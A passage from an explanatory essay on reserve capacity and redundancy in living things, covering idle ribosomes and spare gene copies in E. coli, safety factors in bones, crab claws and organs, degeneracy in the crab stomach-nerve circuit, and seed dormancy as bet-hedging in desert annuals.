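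Biologists are also unsure what makes the ribosomes idle. *Growth-rate dependency of ribosome abundance and translation elongation rate in Corynebacterium glutamicum* lists several possibilities. Other proteins may lock ribosomes into a dormant state, a chemical signal of starvation may stop them from starting to make proteins, or they may stall for lack of materials. Dormancy would look more like storage for later use, while stalling could simply result from hunger. According to the review *Rippling life on a dormant planet*, growing *E. coli* cells contain enough of the locking proteins to bind about a third of their ribosomes.

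The size of the ribosome reserve depends on which nutrient is scarce. *Escherichia coli translation strategies differ across carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus limitation conditions* reports that cells short of carbon accumulate idle ribosomes, which let them speed up quickly when food returns. Cells short of phosphorus have unusually few ribosomes. Ribosomes contain a lot of RNA, which requires phosphorus, so making them uses up the nutrient these cells lack. This pattern fits the idea that selection favors a reserve when its benefit outweighs the drawback of using resources to build it.

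A long laboratory experiment is harder to interpret. In *Proteome partitioning constraints in long-term laboratory evolution*, Mori, Patsalo and colleagues (2024) studied *E. coli* that had evolved on glucose for 40,000 generations. The cells had shed some idle metabolic enzymes, but their growth law had the same slope and excess as the ancestor's.

These cells received fresh food once a day and grew for about seven hours. For that growth period, the 1/*T* rule gives a best reserve about one-third of the measured size. But the rule assumes rich food, and cells grow more slowly on glucose alone. In the 2017 model, the best reserve is larger when growth is slower, so the model predicts a smaller decline than the 1/*T* rule. The excess did not change, perhaps because daily famine maintained the reserve or because few mutations can shrink it without doing other damage.

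### Extra copies of tRNA and rRNA genes

A cell needs a lot of RNA to build ribosomes quickly. It can make many proteins from a single RNA copy of a gene, but tRNAs and ribosomal RNA (rRNA), which forms the core of the ribosome, are finished products. Extra gene copies can help the cell make them faster. *E. coli* has seven copies of its rRNA genes and 86 tRNA genes for only 42 types of tRNA.

In *The layered costs and benefits of translational redundancy*, Raval, Ngan and colleagues (2023) tested how useful these copies are. They made 43 strains that lacked tRNA genes, rRNA genes, enzymes that modify tRNAs, or some combination of these.

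Twenty of the strains lacked a single tRNA gene, and all but one of the deleted genes had a known backup. In most cases the backup was another gene for the same tRNA, which is strict redundancy. In five strains it was a different tRNA that could do the missing one's job after an enzyme modified it, which is degeneracy.

In a rich medium of glucose and amino acids, 18 of the 20 strains grew more slowly than normal *E. coli*. The average loss was 12% for strains with one kind of backup and 16% for strains with the other. When the team halved the glucose and amino acids, the average loss almost disappeared.

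In poor media, E. coli strains missing tRNA genes often grew faster than normal. Of the 23 strains tested, including three that lacked several tRNA genes, seven grew faster on succinate, 15 on glycerol and nine on galactose, while only two or three grew more slowly.

Results in two other rich broths were mixed. Ten of the 20 single-gene strains differed significantly from normal in at least one broth, and six of those grew faster, so rich food alone doesn't guarantee that every copy is useful. But across the media, gene loss tended to do more harm, or less good, where normal cells grew faster. This was true of 26 of 28 strains, and the relationship was statistically significant in 11 of them.

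The team also moved 27 strains between rich and poor media. After a move to poor food, 10 grew faster than normal and 1 grew more slowly. After a move to rich food, 11 grew more slowly in at least one of the two pairs of media and 2 grew faster. The extra copies therefore help most when a cell needs to speed up, as the ribosome reserve does.

A cell could avoid much of the burden by switching off the extra genes in poor food, but *E. coli* seems to have limited control over them. Of the 42 types of tRNA, 26 made up a similar share of the total in a rich and a poor medium. In four strains with deleted tRNA genes, the remaining copies didn't make up the shortfall. The number of genes largely determines how much of each tRNA the cell makes, so a cell with enough genes for rich food makes too much tRNA in poor food.

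Whether an extra gene copy is worth keeping depends on how often the cell encounters rich food. In the three poor media, normal cells grew at only about 10% to 25% of their rate in rich broth, so they would double as many times in one hour in rich broth as in four to ten hours in poor media. If losing the extra copy slowed growth by 10% in rich food and sped it up by 10% in poor food, selection would favour keeping it if the cell spent more than about 10% to 20% of its growing time in rich food.

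The rRNA genes followed a similar pattern, but the remaining copies compensated better for the lost ones. Deleting up to three of the seven copies had little effect in rich media, partly because the others can increase their output. Deleting four slowed growth in rich media but was increasingly beneficial in poor media. These deletions also removed some tRNA genes, so the experiment can't completely separate the effects of losing each type of gene.

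The rRNA gene copies in *E. coli* aren't identical. Kurylo and colleagues found that when nutrients are scarce, the cell makes more ribosomes from copies with a slightly different sequence, and that this variant can change which other genes the cell uses. Some copies may therefore persist because they serve a distinct function.

### Proteins for conditions that haven't arrived

Ribosomes and tRNAs are only part of the cell's spare capacity. *Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs* (O'Brien, Utrilla and Palsson, 2016) estimates how much of its total protein *E. coli* uses in 16 environments by comparing measured amounts of each protein with a computer model of what the cell needs to grow.

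They distinguish protein not used in the current environment, such as a glycerol transporter when the only food is glucose, from enzymes working below capacity. In some environments, nearly half of the cell's protein was unused. The unused share was generally larger where cells grew more slowly, and it was relatively low on glucose, the food used for the estimate of 22% to 31% in the first section.

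Unused protein also helps explain why *E. coli* grows faster on some foods than others. When O'Brien and colleagues assumed the same level of unused protein on every food, their predicted growth rates for eight foods had a correlation of only 0.39 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.82 when they included the measured amounts of completely unused protein and added eight more environments, and to 0.98 when they also included enzymes working below capacity. This last improvement may be partly circular, because estimates of how hard an enzyme is working depend on how fast material flows through the cell, which rises with growth.

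Much of the unused protein would be useful if conditions changed. When carbon is scarce, *E. coli* makes more of the proteins for handling other carbon sources. In simulations, these proteins helped when a new carbon source appeared. Preparing for new nitrogen sources didn't help, because nitrogen wasn't limiting growth.

Experiments on bacteria that switch foods also show the benefit of preparation. Zhu and Dai (2024), in *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, review cases in which cells pause while they make the enzymes for a new food. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and switches to lactose, this pause can disappear if experimenters have already made the cells produce more of the lactose enzymes. Forcing cells to make useless protein can lengthen such pauses, so spare protein helps only if it suits the next food. *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially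 predictable environments* (2025) models a trade-off in which making proteins in advance shortens the pause but slows growth in the meantime.

Some apparent excess meets a cell's current needs rather than preparing it for future ones. Enzymes work more slowly when the molecules they process are scarce, so a cell short of nutrients may need more of an enzyme to process the same amount. Seeger, Pinheiro and Lässig (2026), in *Enzyme kinetics shapes the growth response of metabolic networks*, predict how protein levels change under nutrient limitation from the properties of each enzyme and the severity of the shortage in its pathway. To the extent that such models succeed, an enzyme working below its maximum rate may not be spare, since removing some of it would slow growth.

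Other unused protein could come from imperfect control, since genes that are nominally switched off often leak a little protein. Zhu and Dai report that many wild yeast strains leak more of the proteins for using galactose than laboratory strains do, so tighter control can evolve. The leakier strains switch from glucose to galactose with little or no pause but grow more slowly on glucose, so tighter control suits a yeast that rarely has to switch.

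## Safety margins in bones, guts and kidneys

Animals have reserve capacity in whole organs, and biologists measure it with the safety factor, a ratio from engineering. It is a structure's capacity divided by the largest load it normally meets. A leg bone that breaks under 300 kilograms and normally carries at most 100 has a safety factor of 3.

*Safety factors as a 'design' principle of animal form and function* (Hicks and Wang, 2021) traces the idea of safety factors in biology to a 1906 lecture by the physiologist Samuel Meltzer. Several of his contemporaries thought that nature wastes neither material nor energy, so living things could not have excess capacity. Later zoologists and physiologists mostly overlooked the lecture. R. McNeill Alexander applied safety factors to skeletons in the early 1980s, and Jared Diamond extended them to organs such as the intestine a decade later, calling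 his approach "quantitative evolutionary design".

Alexander calculated safety margins by dividing capacity by the maximum load, whereas physiologists often divide it by the normal load. A gut can therefore seem to have a larger margin than a bone just because its capacity was divided by its normal load and the bone's by its maximum load.

The table compares some animal structures with engineered ones. The values for bones and tendons come from *Optimization of Skeletal Structure in Vertebrates* (Alexander, 1992), and those for crab claws come from *Cuticle Strength and the Size-Dependence of Safety Factors in Cancer Crab Claws* (Palmer, Taylor and Barton, 1999). The intestine's value follows from a measurement in *Simultaneous Manipulation of Intestinal Capacities and Nutrient Loads in Mice* (Hammond, 1996). The figure for lifts comes from Hicks and Wang, and those for aircraft and spacecraft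 come from *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014).

| Structure | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| Long bones of various animals | 2 to 5 |
| Most leg and tail tendons in mammals | about 10 |
| Claws of six species of crab | 2 to 7 |
| Small intestine of a mouse that has never bred | about 2.8 |
| Cable of a passenger lift | 12 |
| Aircraft | 1.5 |
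| Spacecraft | 1.4 |

Lifts that carry only food have much lower safety factors than passenger lifts, because a broken cable would do less harm. An aircraft crash is as bad as a lift accident, but extra strength adds weight, which is a far greater disadvantage in an aircraft than in a lift.

### Alexander's cost model

Alexander combined these considerations in a model of bones. Selection should favour the strength that minimises

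total cost = *c*·*S*^(2/3) + *P*(*S*)·*F*,

where *S* is the safety factor, *c* is the cost of growing and using a bone with a safety factor of 1, *P*(*S*) is the probability that the bone fails, and *F* is the cost of a failure. The power of 2/3 reflects the geometry of bending. A bone twice as thick is eight times as strong but only four times as heavy, so weight rises more slowly than strength.

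A bone's probability of failure depends mainly on how much peak loads vary. Left and right bones in the same bird are so similar in strength that variation in strength can't matter much. Alexander assumed that peak loads follow a lognormal distribution, in which most loads are near the typical value and a few are much larger.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the penalty for a failure is 100. About one animal in 100 meets a load more than twice the typical peak when loads are steady, compared with about one in 12 when loads are variable. The last column keeps the variable loads but makes the penalty for bone ten times as large.

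| Safety factor | Total cost, steady loads | Total cost, variable loads | Total cost, variable loads and expensive bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 29.3 |

The best safety factor in the table rises from 3 to 4 when loads become more variable, then falls back to 3 when the penalty for added bone increases. If fractions are allowed, the best values are about 2.5, 4.0 and 2.6. The penalty has to rise tenfold to offset a fairly modest increase in the variability of loads.

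Too little strength also does more harm than too much. With variable loads, a safety factor of 5 does only about 7% more harm than a safety factor of 4, while a safety factor of 2 does three and a half times as much. Selection should therefore act more strongly against weak bones than against bones that are somewhat too strong. If failure does little enough harm, however, the best safety factor is zero, and the bone should disappear.

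The model allows some bones to break. Alexander reports healed fractures in about 0.5% of long bones in birds and 3% in some Native American populations. These figures leave out individuals that died of their fractures, so the true failure rate is higher.

The model's exact predictions are difficult to test. Biologists usually measure the burden of growing and moving a bone in energy and the harm of breaking it in deaths, and nobody knows how much energy is equivalent to a given risk of death. Alexander therefore relies on qualitative predictions. For example, he suggests that some moas, the extinct flightless birds of New Zealand, had immensely thick legs because they had no predators to run from, and heavy legs are less of a burden to a bird that seldom runs.

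### A test on crab claws

Palmer and colleagues tested the more specific prediction that larger crabs should have larger safety factors. Larger crabs' claws have more time to accumulate cracks between moults, and a damaged claw handicaps these crabs for longer. Their claws may also meet a wider range of forces, because larger crabs use them more for fighting.

The team got crabs to bite a force gauge as hard as they could, usually seven or eight times with each claw. After each crab had shed its claws, the team hung a container from the claw's fixed finger and poured in sand until the finger broke. The team therefore measured load and strength in the same claw, whereas most studies estimate them from different animals.

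Across the six species, doubling the length of the claw's palm raised the safety factor by about half. Within species, the trend was statistically clear only in the two with the widest size ranges. Larger crabs had relatively thicker claw shells, as the theory predicts, but also relatively weaker bites, which the team could not explain. The extra strength may be for withstanding the forces in a fight, which the experiment didn't measure.

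The increase with size is still informative, because safety factors should fall as animals get larger if small animals need disproportionately strong parts only because of how those parts grow. Safety factors do fall with size in horsetail plants, whose small stems are about ten times as overbuilt as large ones. The excess strength of a young horsetail may be a by-product of growing into a large one.

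### Mice with less intestine or more to digest

Experimenters can change the capacity of an intestine by removing part of it. Hammond found that mice that had never bred had 180% reserve capacity for absorbing nutrients, so their intestines could absorb 2.8 times the normal load. Removing half of the intestine would leave capacity for 1.4 times the load, while removing 70% would leave only 0.84 times. Consistent with these figures, mice that lost up to half of the intestine ate as much as before and digested their food as efficiently, but none survived losing 70%.

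Regrowth makes the agreement less exact. Ten weeks after surgery, the intestine had recovered its normal mass and its capacity to absorb glucose. In nursing mice, it grew to four times the mass left after surgery in mice that had never bred. The reserve kept the animals alive while they grew more intestine, and the mice that lost 70% may have died because they had too little capacity left to begin regrowth.

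Experimenters can also increase the load. *Metabolic Ceilings Under a Combination of Peak Energy Demands* (Hammond, 1994) describes an experiment on female mice kept at 23 °C or 5 °C. Some had never bred, and others were nursing about 5, 8 or 14 pups. Mothers of 14 pups were already producing as much milk as they could at 23 °C, and mice without pups were eating nearly as much as they could at 5 °C. When mothers nursed in the cold, the extra food they ate for nursing and the extra food they ate to keep warm added together, which would have been impossible if the intestine had set both limits.

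The mothers managed this partly by growing larger intestines, livers and kidneys, but the safety factors of three intestinal enzymes and transporters still fell towards 1 as the mice ate more. Much of the reserve capacity in a mouse without pups is therefore excess only while demand is low.

Biologists still disagree about what stops nursing mice from eating more at room temperature. *Limits to sustained energy intake XXII* lists several explanations for why they eat more in the cold. For example, the mothers may be unable to shed body heat fast enough in warm conditions, or their pups may need more energy when it is cold. On either explanation, something other than the intestine sets the limit at room temperature.

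A larger intestine takes more energy to maintain. Karasov, Martínez del Rio and Caviedes-Vidal (2011) report in *Ecological Physiology of Diet and Digestive Systems* that the digestive tract and liver may account for 20% to 25% of a vertebrate's respiration. They conclude that, before an animal has had time to adjust, its digestive capacity is usually less than twice the load, which is lower than Hammond's figure of 2.8. They also warn that this ratio is difficult to measure, so the difference may come partly from the methods.

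An animal that can enlarge its intestine needs only enough spare capacity to last until the new tissue is ready. Idle ribosomes in *E. coli* similarly provide capacity when food suddenly arrives, until the cell can make more.

### Kidneys

People have two kidneys, each with spare capacity, so they have both redundancy and reserve. Donating a kidney removes about half of the body's filtering units, but most living donors remain healthy because the remaining kidney enlarges and filters more blood. Two healthy kidneys therefore have roughly twice the capacity everyday life requires, or more.

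Kidney donors are unusually healthy because doctors turn away people with signs of kidney disease. Their later risk of kidney failure is small, but higher than that of equally healthy people who kept both kidneys. The second kidney is thus useful in rare cases, though most people could live without it.

In Alexander's model, a large kidney reserve can be worth having even if people usually die of something else, because an organ should gain capacity until the next increase would reduce fitness as much as the failures it would prevent. If extra capacity reduces fitness less in a kidney than in a heart, kidneys should fail less often. Selection therefore need not make all organs equally likely to fail, and a commentary in the Evolution and Medicine Review draws the same conclusion from work by Laird and Sherratt.

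### Symmorphosis

In 1981, Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed a stricter kind of economy called symmorphosis, the hypothesis that animals build and maintain only as much structure as they need. For the system that carries oxygen, an animal's maximum rate of oxygen use during hard exercise sets that need.

Oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, which the heart pumps to the muscles. There the oxygen moves out of tiny vessels called capillaries and into the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that use it to release energy. If the mitochondria can't use any more oxygen, larger lungs don't help the animal run harder. Symmorphosis therefore predicts that every step has about the same maximum capacity.

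Taylor, Weibel and Hans Hoppeler tested this by comparing athletic mammals with less athletic ones of similar size, such as dogs with goats and horses with cattle. The athletic species could use about two and a half times as much oxygen per kilogram, and their muscles had more mitochondria in roughly the same proportion. They had more capillaries too, but the difference was smaller, and their blood made up for the rest by carrying more oxygen. Their hearts also fitted the hypothesis, because they pumped more blood with each beat.

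The lungs of the less athletic species, however, could take up considerably more oxygen than the rest of the system could use. The athletic species used more of their lung capacity. Racehorses can even need more oxygen than their lungs can take up, so the oxygen in their blood falls during a hard gallop.

One explanation is that lungs are harder to enlarge. Training can increase the mitochondria in a muscle within weeks but does little to an adult's lungs. The lungs are also exposed to changes outside the body, such as thin air at high altitude. Alexander's model would favour a larger margin in an organ that faces more variable conditions, and spare capacity matters more when the animal can't add it as needed.

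Symmorphosis and safety factors can be compatible, because a system with no excess at its maximum load can still have a large margin on an ordinary day, as the intestines of the mice did. In Hammond's 1994 experiment, the enzyme that splits table sugar also produced glucose about as fast as the intestine could absorb it, and the two capacities stayed matched as the mice ate more. But a capacity that exactly matches the maximum load leaves no protection against an even larger load. This is serious for a bone, which may break the first time a load exceeds its strength, whereas an animal that runs short of oxygen can usually slow down.

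### Why measured margins can mislead

Estimates of safety factors are uncertain because biologists rarely know the largest loads that animals meet in the wild. *Tibial Biomechanics and Adaptive Response to Mechanical Stimuli in the Green Iguana* used strain gauges to measure how much the shinbones of seven iguanas deformed on a treadmill. At the highest speed, peak compression on the back of the bone averaged about 0.045%. Bone generally begins to suffer permanent damage when compressed by about 0.6% to 0.8%, which would give the iguanas a safety factor above 13. But iguanas climb trees, and a fall could load the bone far more than a treadmill does. The measurements also varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as the average.

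For very large or extinct animals, researchers often have to infer loads from bone shape and trends across species. *The evolutionary biomechanics of locomotor function in giant land animals* warns against assuming that safety factors follow the same trend in all of them.

Even a correct measurement of excess strength may not show why it exists. Most tendons are about ten times as strong as they need to be, but Alexander attributes their thickness to the need for stiffness. A thin tendon stretches more, so the muscle pulling on it has to shorten further and needs longer, heavier fibres. The combined weight of muscle and tendon is lowest when the tendon's cross-section is about 1/34 of the muscle's. At that thickness, the muscle's strongest steady pull puts only about a tenth of the breaking stress on the tendon. Most of the mammal tendons measured were close to this optimum, so their extra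 strength is probably a by-product. Tendons that act as springs in running have to stretch and have much smaller safety margins.

Bones may have extra strength for the same reason. A similar calculation for stiffness predicts a peak stress of about 70 megapascals in leg bones, which corresponds to a safety factor of about 3. Real bones often reach that stress in strenuous activity, so the measurements fit both theories and can't show whether selection acted on strength or stiffness.

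Some reserve also makes up for later losses. Kidneys usually filter less blood as people age, so people may be using capacity at 80 that they didn't need at 20. Selection protects this margin less well in old age, for reasons discussed in a later section.

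## Different mechanisms for the same rhythm in the crab's stomach nerves

A larger gut or a thicker bone gives an animal more of the same part. Nervous systems often rely on degeneracy instead, in which structurally different parts can compensate for one another. A well-studied case is the small circuit of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Two crabs can produce almost the same rhythm with very different amounts of the proteins that generate it.

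### How the circuit makes its rhythm

The circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 26 to 30 neurons, according to *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second throughout the animal's life and helps process food.

A neuron fires an electrical pulse when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough. Ion channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane, control this voltage by letting charged atoms through. Sodium channels, for example, open quickly and start a pulse, and several kinds of potassium channel bring the voltage back down. The more channels of one type a neuron has, the more current can flow when they open. Biologists call this capacity to carry current conductance.

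The rhythm has three phases. A pacemaker group of three neurons fires a burst of pulses, which keeps the other neurons in the circuit silent. When the burst ends, a neuron called LP recovers first and fires a burst. A group of five to eight neurons called PY recovers more slowly and fires next. The pacemaker then starts another cycle. The order depends on how quickly each type of neuron recovers and on the strength of the synapses, the connections through which neurons inhibit one another.

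### Twenty million model circuits

If the rhythm required exact settings, each animal would have to make every channel and synapse at close to the right level. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested whether the rhythm requires such precision by simulating a very large number of circuits. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and the PY group, with seven synapses between them.

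The team used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different conductances. Each of the four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP had five possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. Each of the three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths. The team simulated every combination, a total of 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

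They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, which have the same circuit. The strict test used 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A model passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Requirement | Model circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
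| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

All 150 combinations of model neurons could pass the strict test with suitable synapses. Among the circuits that passed, six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak. In lobsters, PY usually starts firing just before LP stops, which strong inhibition from LP would presumably prevent. Even among the 633 circuits with nearly identical rhythms, most synapses varied over the full range.

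The neurons' own channels may have less room to vary than the synapses between them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports on one hundred model circuits with similar activity but widely differing conductances. The circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the channels within each neuron.

The working circuits that Prinz and colleagues found may be less robust than they look. Some had synapses of zero strength, but a synapse that seems useless in the model may be necessary in an animal. In isolation, the model neurons all fired regularly, whereas real neurons can fire chaotically. If even one neuron is chaotic, the circuit can keep a regular rhythm only if every neuron receives input from another. Prinz and colleagues also tested the circuits under only one set of conditions. Real circuits change their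 rhythm in response to chemical signals, and some of the 452,516 models might fail if they had to do the same.

### Variation among real crabs

Channel levels in real animals vary too. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that measured conductance and gene activity in the same identified neuron typically vary two- to sixfold across crabs. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, found that the amount of RNA made from channel genes varied three- to ninefold in the neurons that drive the crab's heart.

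Measurement error can't explain all of this variation. Every crab has two PD neurons, which belong to the pacemaker group. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that the RNA level of one channel gene differed three- to fourfold between crabs but was closely matched in the two PD neurons of the same crab.

The levels of different channels aren't independent either. Tobin and colleagues found that many pairs rose and fell together, which suggests that a neuron needs channel levels that match one another. Averaging several working combinations can produce one that doesn't work. Marder describes a study of 2,000 model neurons in which 164 fired a single pulse in each burst. A model neuron built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three pulses per burst.

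Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the production of one type of channel and the neuron compensated by changing the density of others. An animal can therefore reach a working combination without inheriting an exact level for every channel.

### Heat and acidity

Temperature changes are a demanding test of these circuits because they affect every channel at once, by different amounts. The Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, lives in water between 3 °C and 24 °C that can change by as much as 10 °C in a day. Many biological processes run 1.5 to 4 times faster with each 10 °C of warming. Warming from 7 °C to 23 °C might therefore speed up one process about twofold and another about ninefold, which could easily upset the timing of the rhythm.

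Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) found in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* that the rhythm speeds up over this range, but each group of neurons still fires at the same point in the cycle. Marder reports that virtually all the crabs tested behave this way, despite their different conductances. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) found in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* that the circuit also stays coordinated with another stomach rhythm about a tenth as fast.

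The hidden differences between crabs begin to matter above 23 °C. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) used drugs to isolate the pacemaker neurons and warmed them from 7 °C to 31 °C. At high temperatures, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped. Complete circuits also break down differently in each animal.

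The temperature at which the rhythm fails depends partly on the crab's recent environment. It seemed to rise after crabs had spent three to four weeks in warm water. Marder's group found a larger difference between crabs caught in different years. The circuits of crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31 °C, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a robust rhythm. At 11 °C, the rhythm looked normal in crabs from all four years.

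Ganglia also tolerated moderate changes in acidity but responded differently to extreme ones. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed 15 ganglia to solutions ranging from pH 5.5 to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. At the extremes, some ganglia kept a normal rhythm while others weakened or fell silent.

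This tolerance is much wider than temperature changes alone would require. In a lobster and another species of crab, blood pH falls by about 0.016 for each degree of warming. Warming from 3 °C to 24 °C would therefore lower it by about a third of a unit, whereas the crab's rhythm survived across a range of 2.7 units. Selection can't have acted directly on tolerance of pH levels that crabs never experience, so some of the tolerance is probably a by-product, perhaps of whatever keeps the circuit working as the temperature changes.

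Stresses can also interact. *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* reports that the highest temperature at which the rhythm stayed normal depended on the acidity of the solution, so a margin measured under one stress may be smaller under two. In a model of a single neuron with three adjustable conductances, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, found that settings with equivalent behaviour can also differ in how well they withstand changes in the potassium around the cell.

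### Why degeneracy is easier to keep than duplication

In their 2001 paper *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy from the repetition of identical parts. One of their examples is the immune system, where antibodies with different structures can bind to the same target. They argued that degeneracy exists at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it.

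A degenerate part, unlike a perfect duplicate, has a function of its own, so most mutations that break it cause some immediate harm, as with yeast genes kept for a second function. Selection removes those mutations even if the organism never needs the part as a backup.

Potassium channels show how this can work. The model neurons that Prinz and colleagues used have three kinds of potassium current. All three lower the neuron's voltage, so more of one can partly make up for less of another. But one flows briefly after the voltage rises, another lasts as long as the voltage is high, and the third depends on calcium building up inside the cell. If one were lost, the other two couldn't fully replace it.

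The backup also takes almost no extra energy, because the part's own job already justifies the energy it uses. Maintaining a spare yeast gene is a burden that makes it poor protection against mutation, but that burden doesn't count against a gene the cell needs anyway.

Degeneracy still gives only limited protection. A part that takes on extra work may do its own job less well, and mutations can still remove its ability to cover for other parts if they leave its own job intact.

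### A measure of degeneracy

In 1999, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure degeneracy. Their method is to disturb some of a system's parts at random and measure how much of the disturbance shows up in the output. If every part had a separate effect, a group containing half the parts would account for half of the total effect on average. If such groups account for more than half on average, the effects of different parts must overlap.

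Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the formula as

*D* = Σₖ [⟨MI(*X*ₖ; *O*)⟩ − (*k*/*n*) · MI(*X*; *O*)],

where *X* is the whole system of *n* parts, *O* is its output and *X*ₖ is a group of *k* disturbed parts. MI stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much the state of the parts reveals about the output. The angle brackets mean an average over all groups of size *k*, and the sum runs over every group size from 1 to *n*.

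For example, suppose two parts together account for 1 bit of the output. If each accounts for 0.5 bits when disturbed alone, *D* is 0. If each accounts for 0.8 bits, *D* is 0.3.

Kocaoglu and Alexander tested the measure on simulated networks of ten genes that switch on and off. At first, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, because the measure can't distinguish a robust gene from an isolated one that never changes. When the researchers made all the genes occasionally switch at random, cutting connections reduced degeneracy, as it should. The measure is also impractical for large systems, because a network of 100 such genes has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to sample.

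### Is the rhythm simply easy to produce?

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many different settings inevitably give similar outputs, because a circuit has many more adjustable settings than its output has features. The working circuits may vary just because the rhythm is easy to produce, so their variety doesn't prove that selection favoured spare mechanisms.

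Simulated evolution supports this reading. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model circuits that evolved to produce the pyloric rhythm with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range. Selection for the rhythm allowed this variety without any separate reward for a backup.

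In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) argue that biologists should expect such variation even in systems that are close to optimal. Near the optimum, performance usually depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and very weakly on others. In a 20-parameter model of the crab circuit, this sensitivity varied by a factor of about ten billion. Because the loss in performance grows with the square of the change, some combinations can vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss.

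Bauer and colleagues calculate that light receptors scattered at random across a human-like retina gather almost as much information as receptors in a perfect grid, and real human retinas are disordered. In an insect's compound eye, the spacing of the receptors also sets the size of each lens, which strongly affects how sharp the image is, so insect eyes are almost as regular as crystals. Parts can vary widely where variation does little harm, whether or not the variation provides a backup.

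Variation between animals also doesn't mean that any one animal can do without one of its parts. Bauer and colleagues point out that the harmless changes usually involve many parameters at once. In the genetic network that guides early fly development, for example, removing a gene would reduce performance even if every other parameter could readjust. The crab simulations show that many circuits can work, but they don't show that a particular crab could lose a channel and keep its rhythm.

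Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can establish how real circuits are built. For example, about 2.2% of the circuits that Prinz and colleagues modelled passed the strict test, but this overstates how easy the rhythm is to produce, because they had already selected neurons with suitable behaviour. Only nine of almost 1.7 million candidate neurons met all their criteria for a pacemaker.

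The temperature experiments are better evidence against the deflationary reading. Marder notes that random searches of model neurons rarely find combinations that keep working as the temperature changes. Yet nearly every crab keeps its rhythm from 7 °C to 23 °C. If crabs were a random sample of the circuits that work at 11 °C, many would fail in warmer water. Selection, probably helped by adjustments during each crab's life, must have favoured combinations that work across the natural range.

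This reply explains why the rhythm is robust, but not why crabs differ. Each crab needs only one combination that works across the temperatures it encounters. The variety among crabs may be incidental, but it can still affect survival if the environment changes. If one crab's rhythm fails at 27 °C and another's at 31 °C, the two would be indistinguishable at 11 °C, but only the second would keep its rhythm in water at 29 °C.

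## Desert plants whose seeds wait out good years

Some desert plants produce seeds that differ in when they sprout, which probably helps their descendants survive. Winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert, in the southwestern United States and northwestern Mexico, sprout after autumn or winter rain, set seed in spring and then die. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, some of their seeds stay dormant even when conditions are favourable. For *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals*, researchers exposed seeds of eight species to many combinations of temperature, moisture and day length. Many living seeds did not sprout under any combination, and usually fewer than half did.

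A seed that stays in the soil during a good year misses a chance to multiply, and it may die before the next good year. The usual explanation for this dormancy is bet-hedging, in which the dormant seeds are insurance against bad years.

### One bad year can cancel ten good ones

Suppose a plant's descendants double in number in good years and fall to a thousandth in bad ones. Ten good years multiply them by 1,024, and a single bad year then returns them almost to their starting number. The ordinary average of the eleven yearly growth factors is about 1.8, but their geometric mean, the eleventh root of their product, is about 1.002.

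If the growth factor is *l*₁ with probability *p* and *l*₂ otherwise, geometric-mean fitness is

*G* = *l*₁^*p* · *l*₂^(1−*p*).

A population grows in the long run if *G* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ln *G* is the average of the logarithms of the growth factors. A factor close to zero has a very large negative logarithm, so one disastrous year can greatly lower *G*.

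Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, give an approximation for moderate variation,

*G* ≈ *μ*·e^(−*σ*²/2*μ*²),

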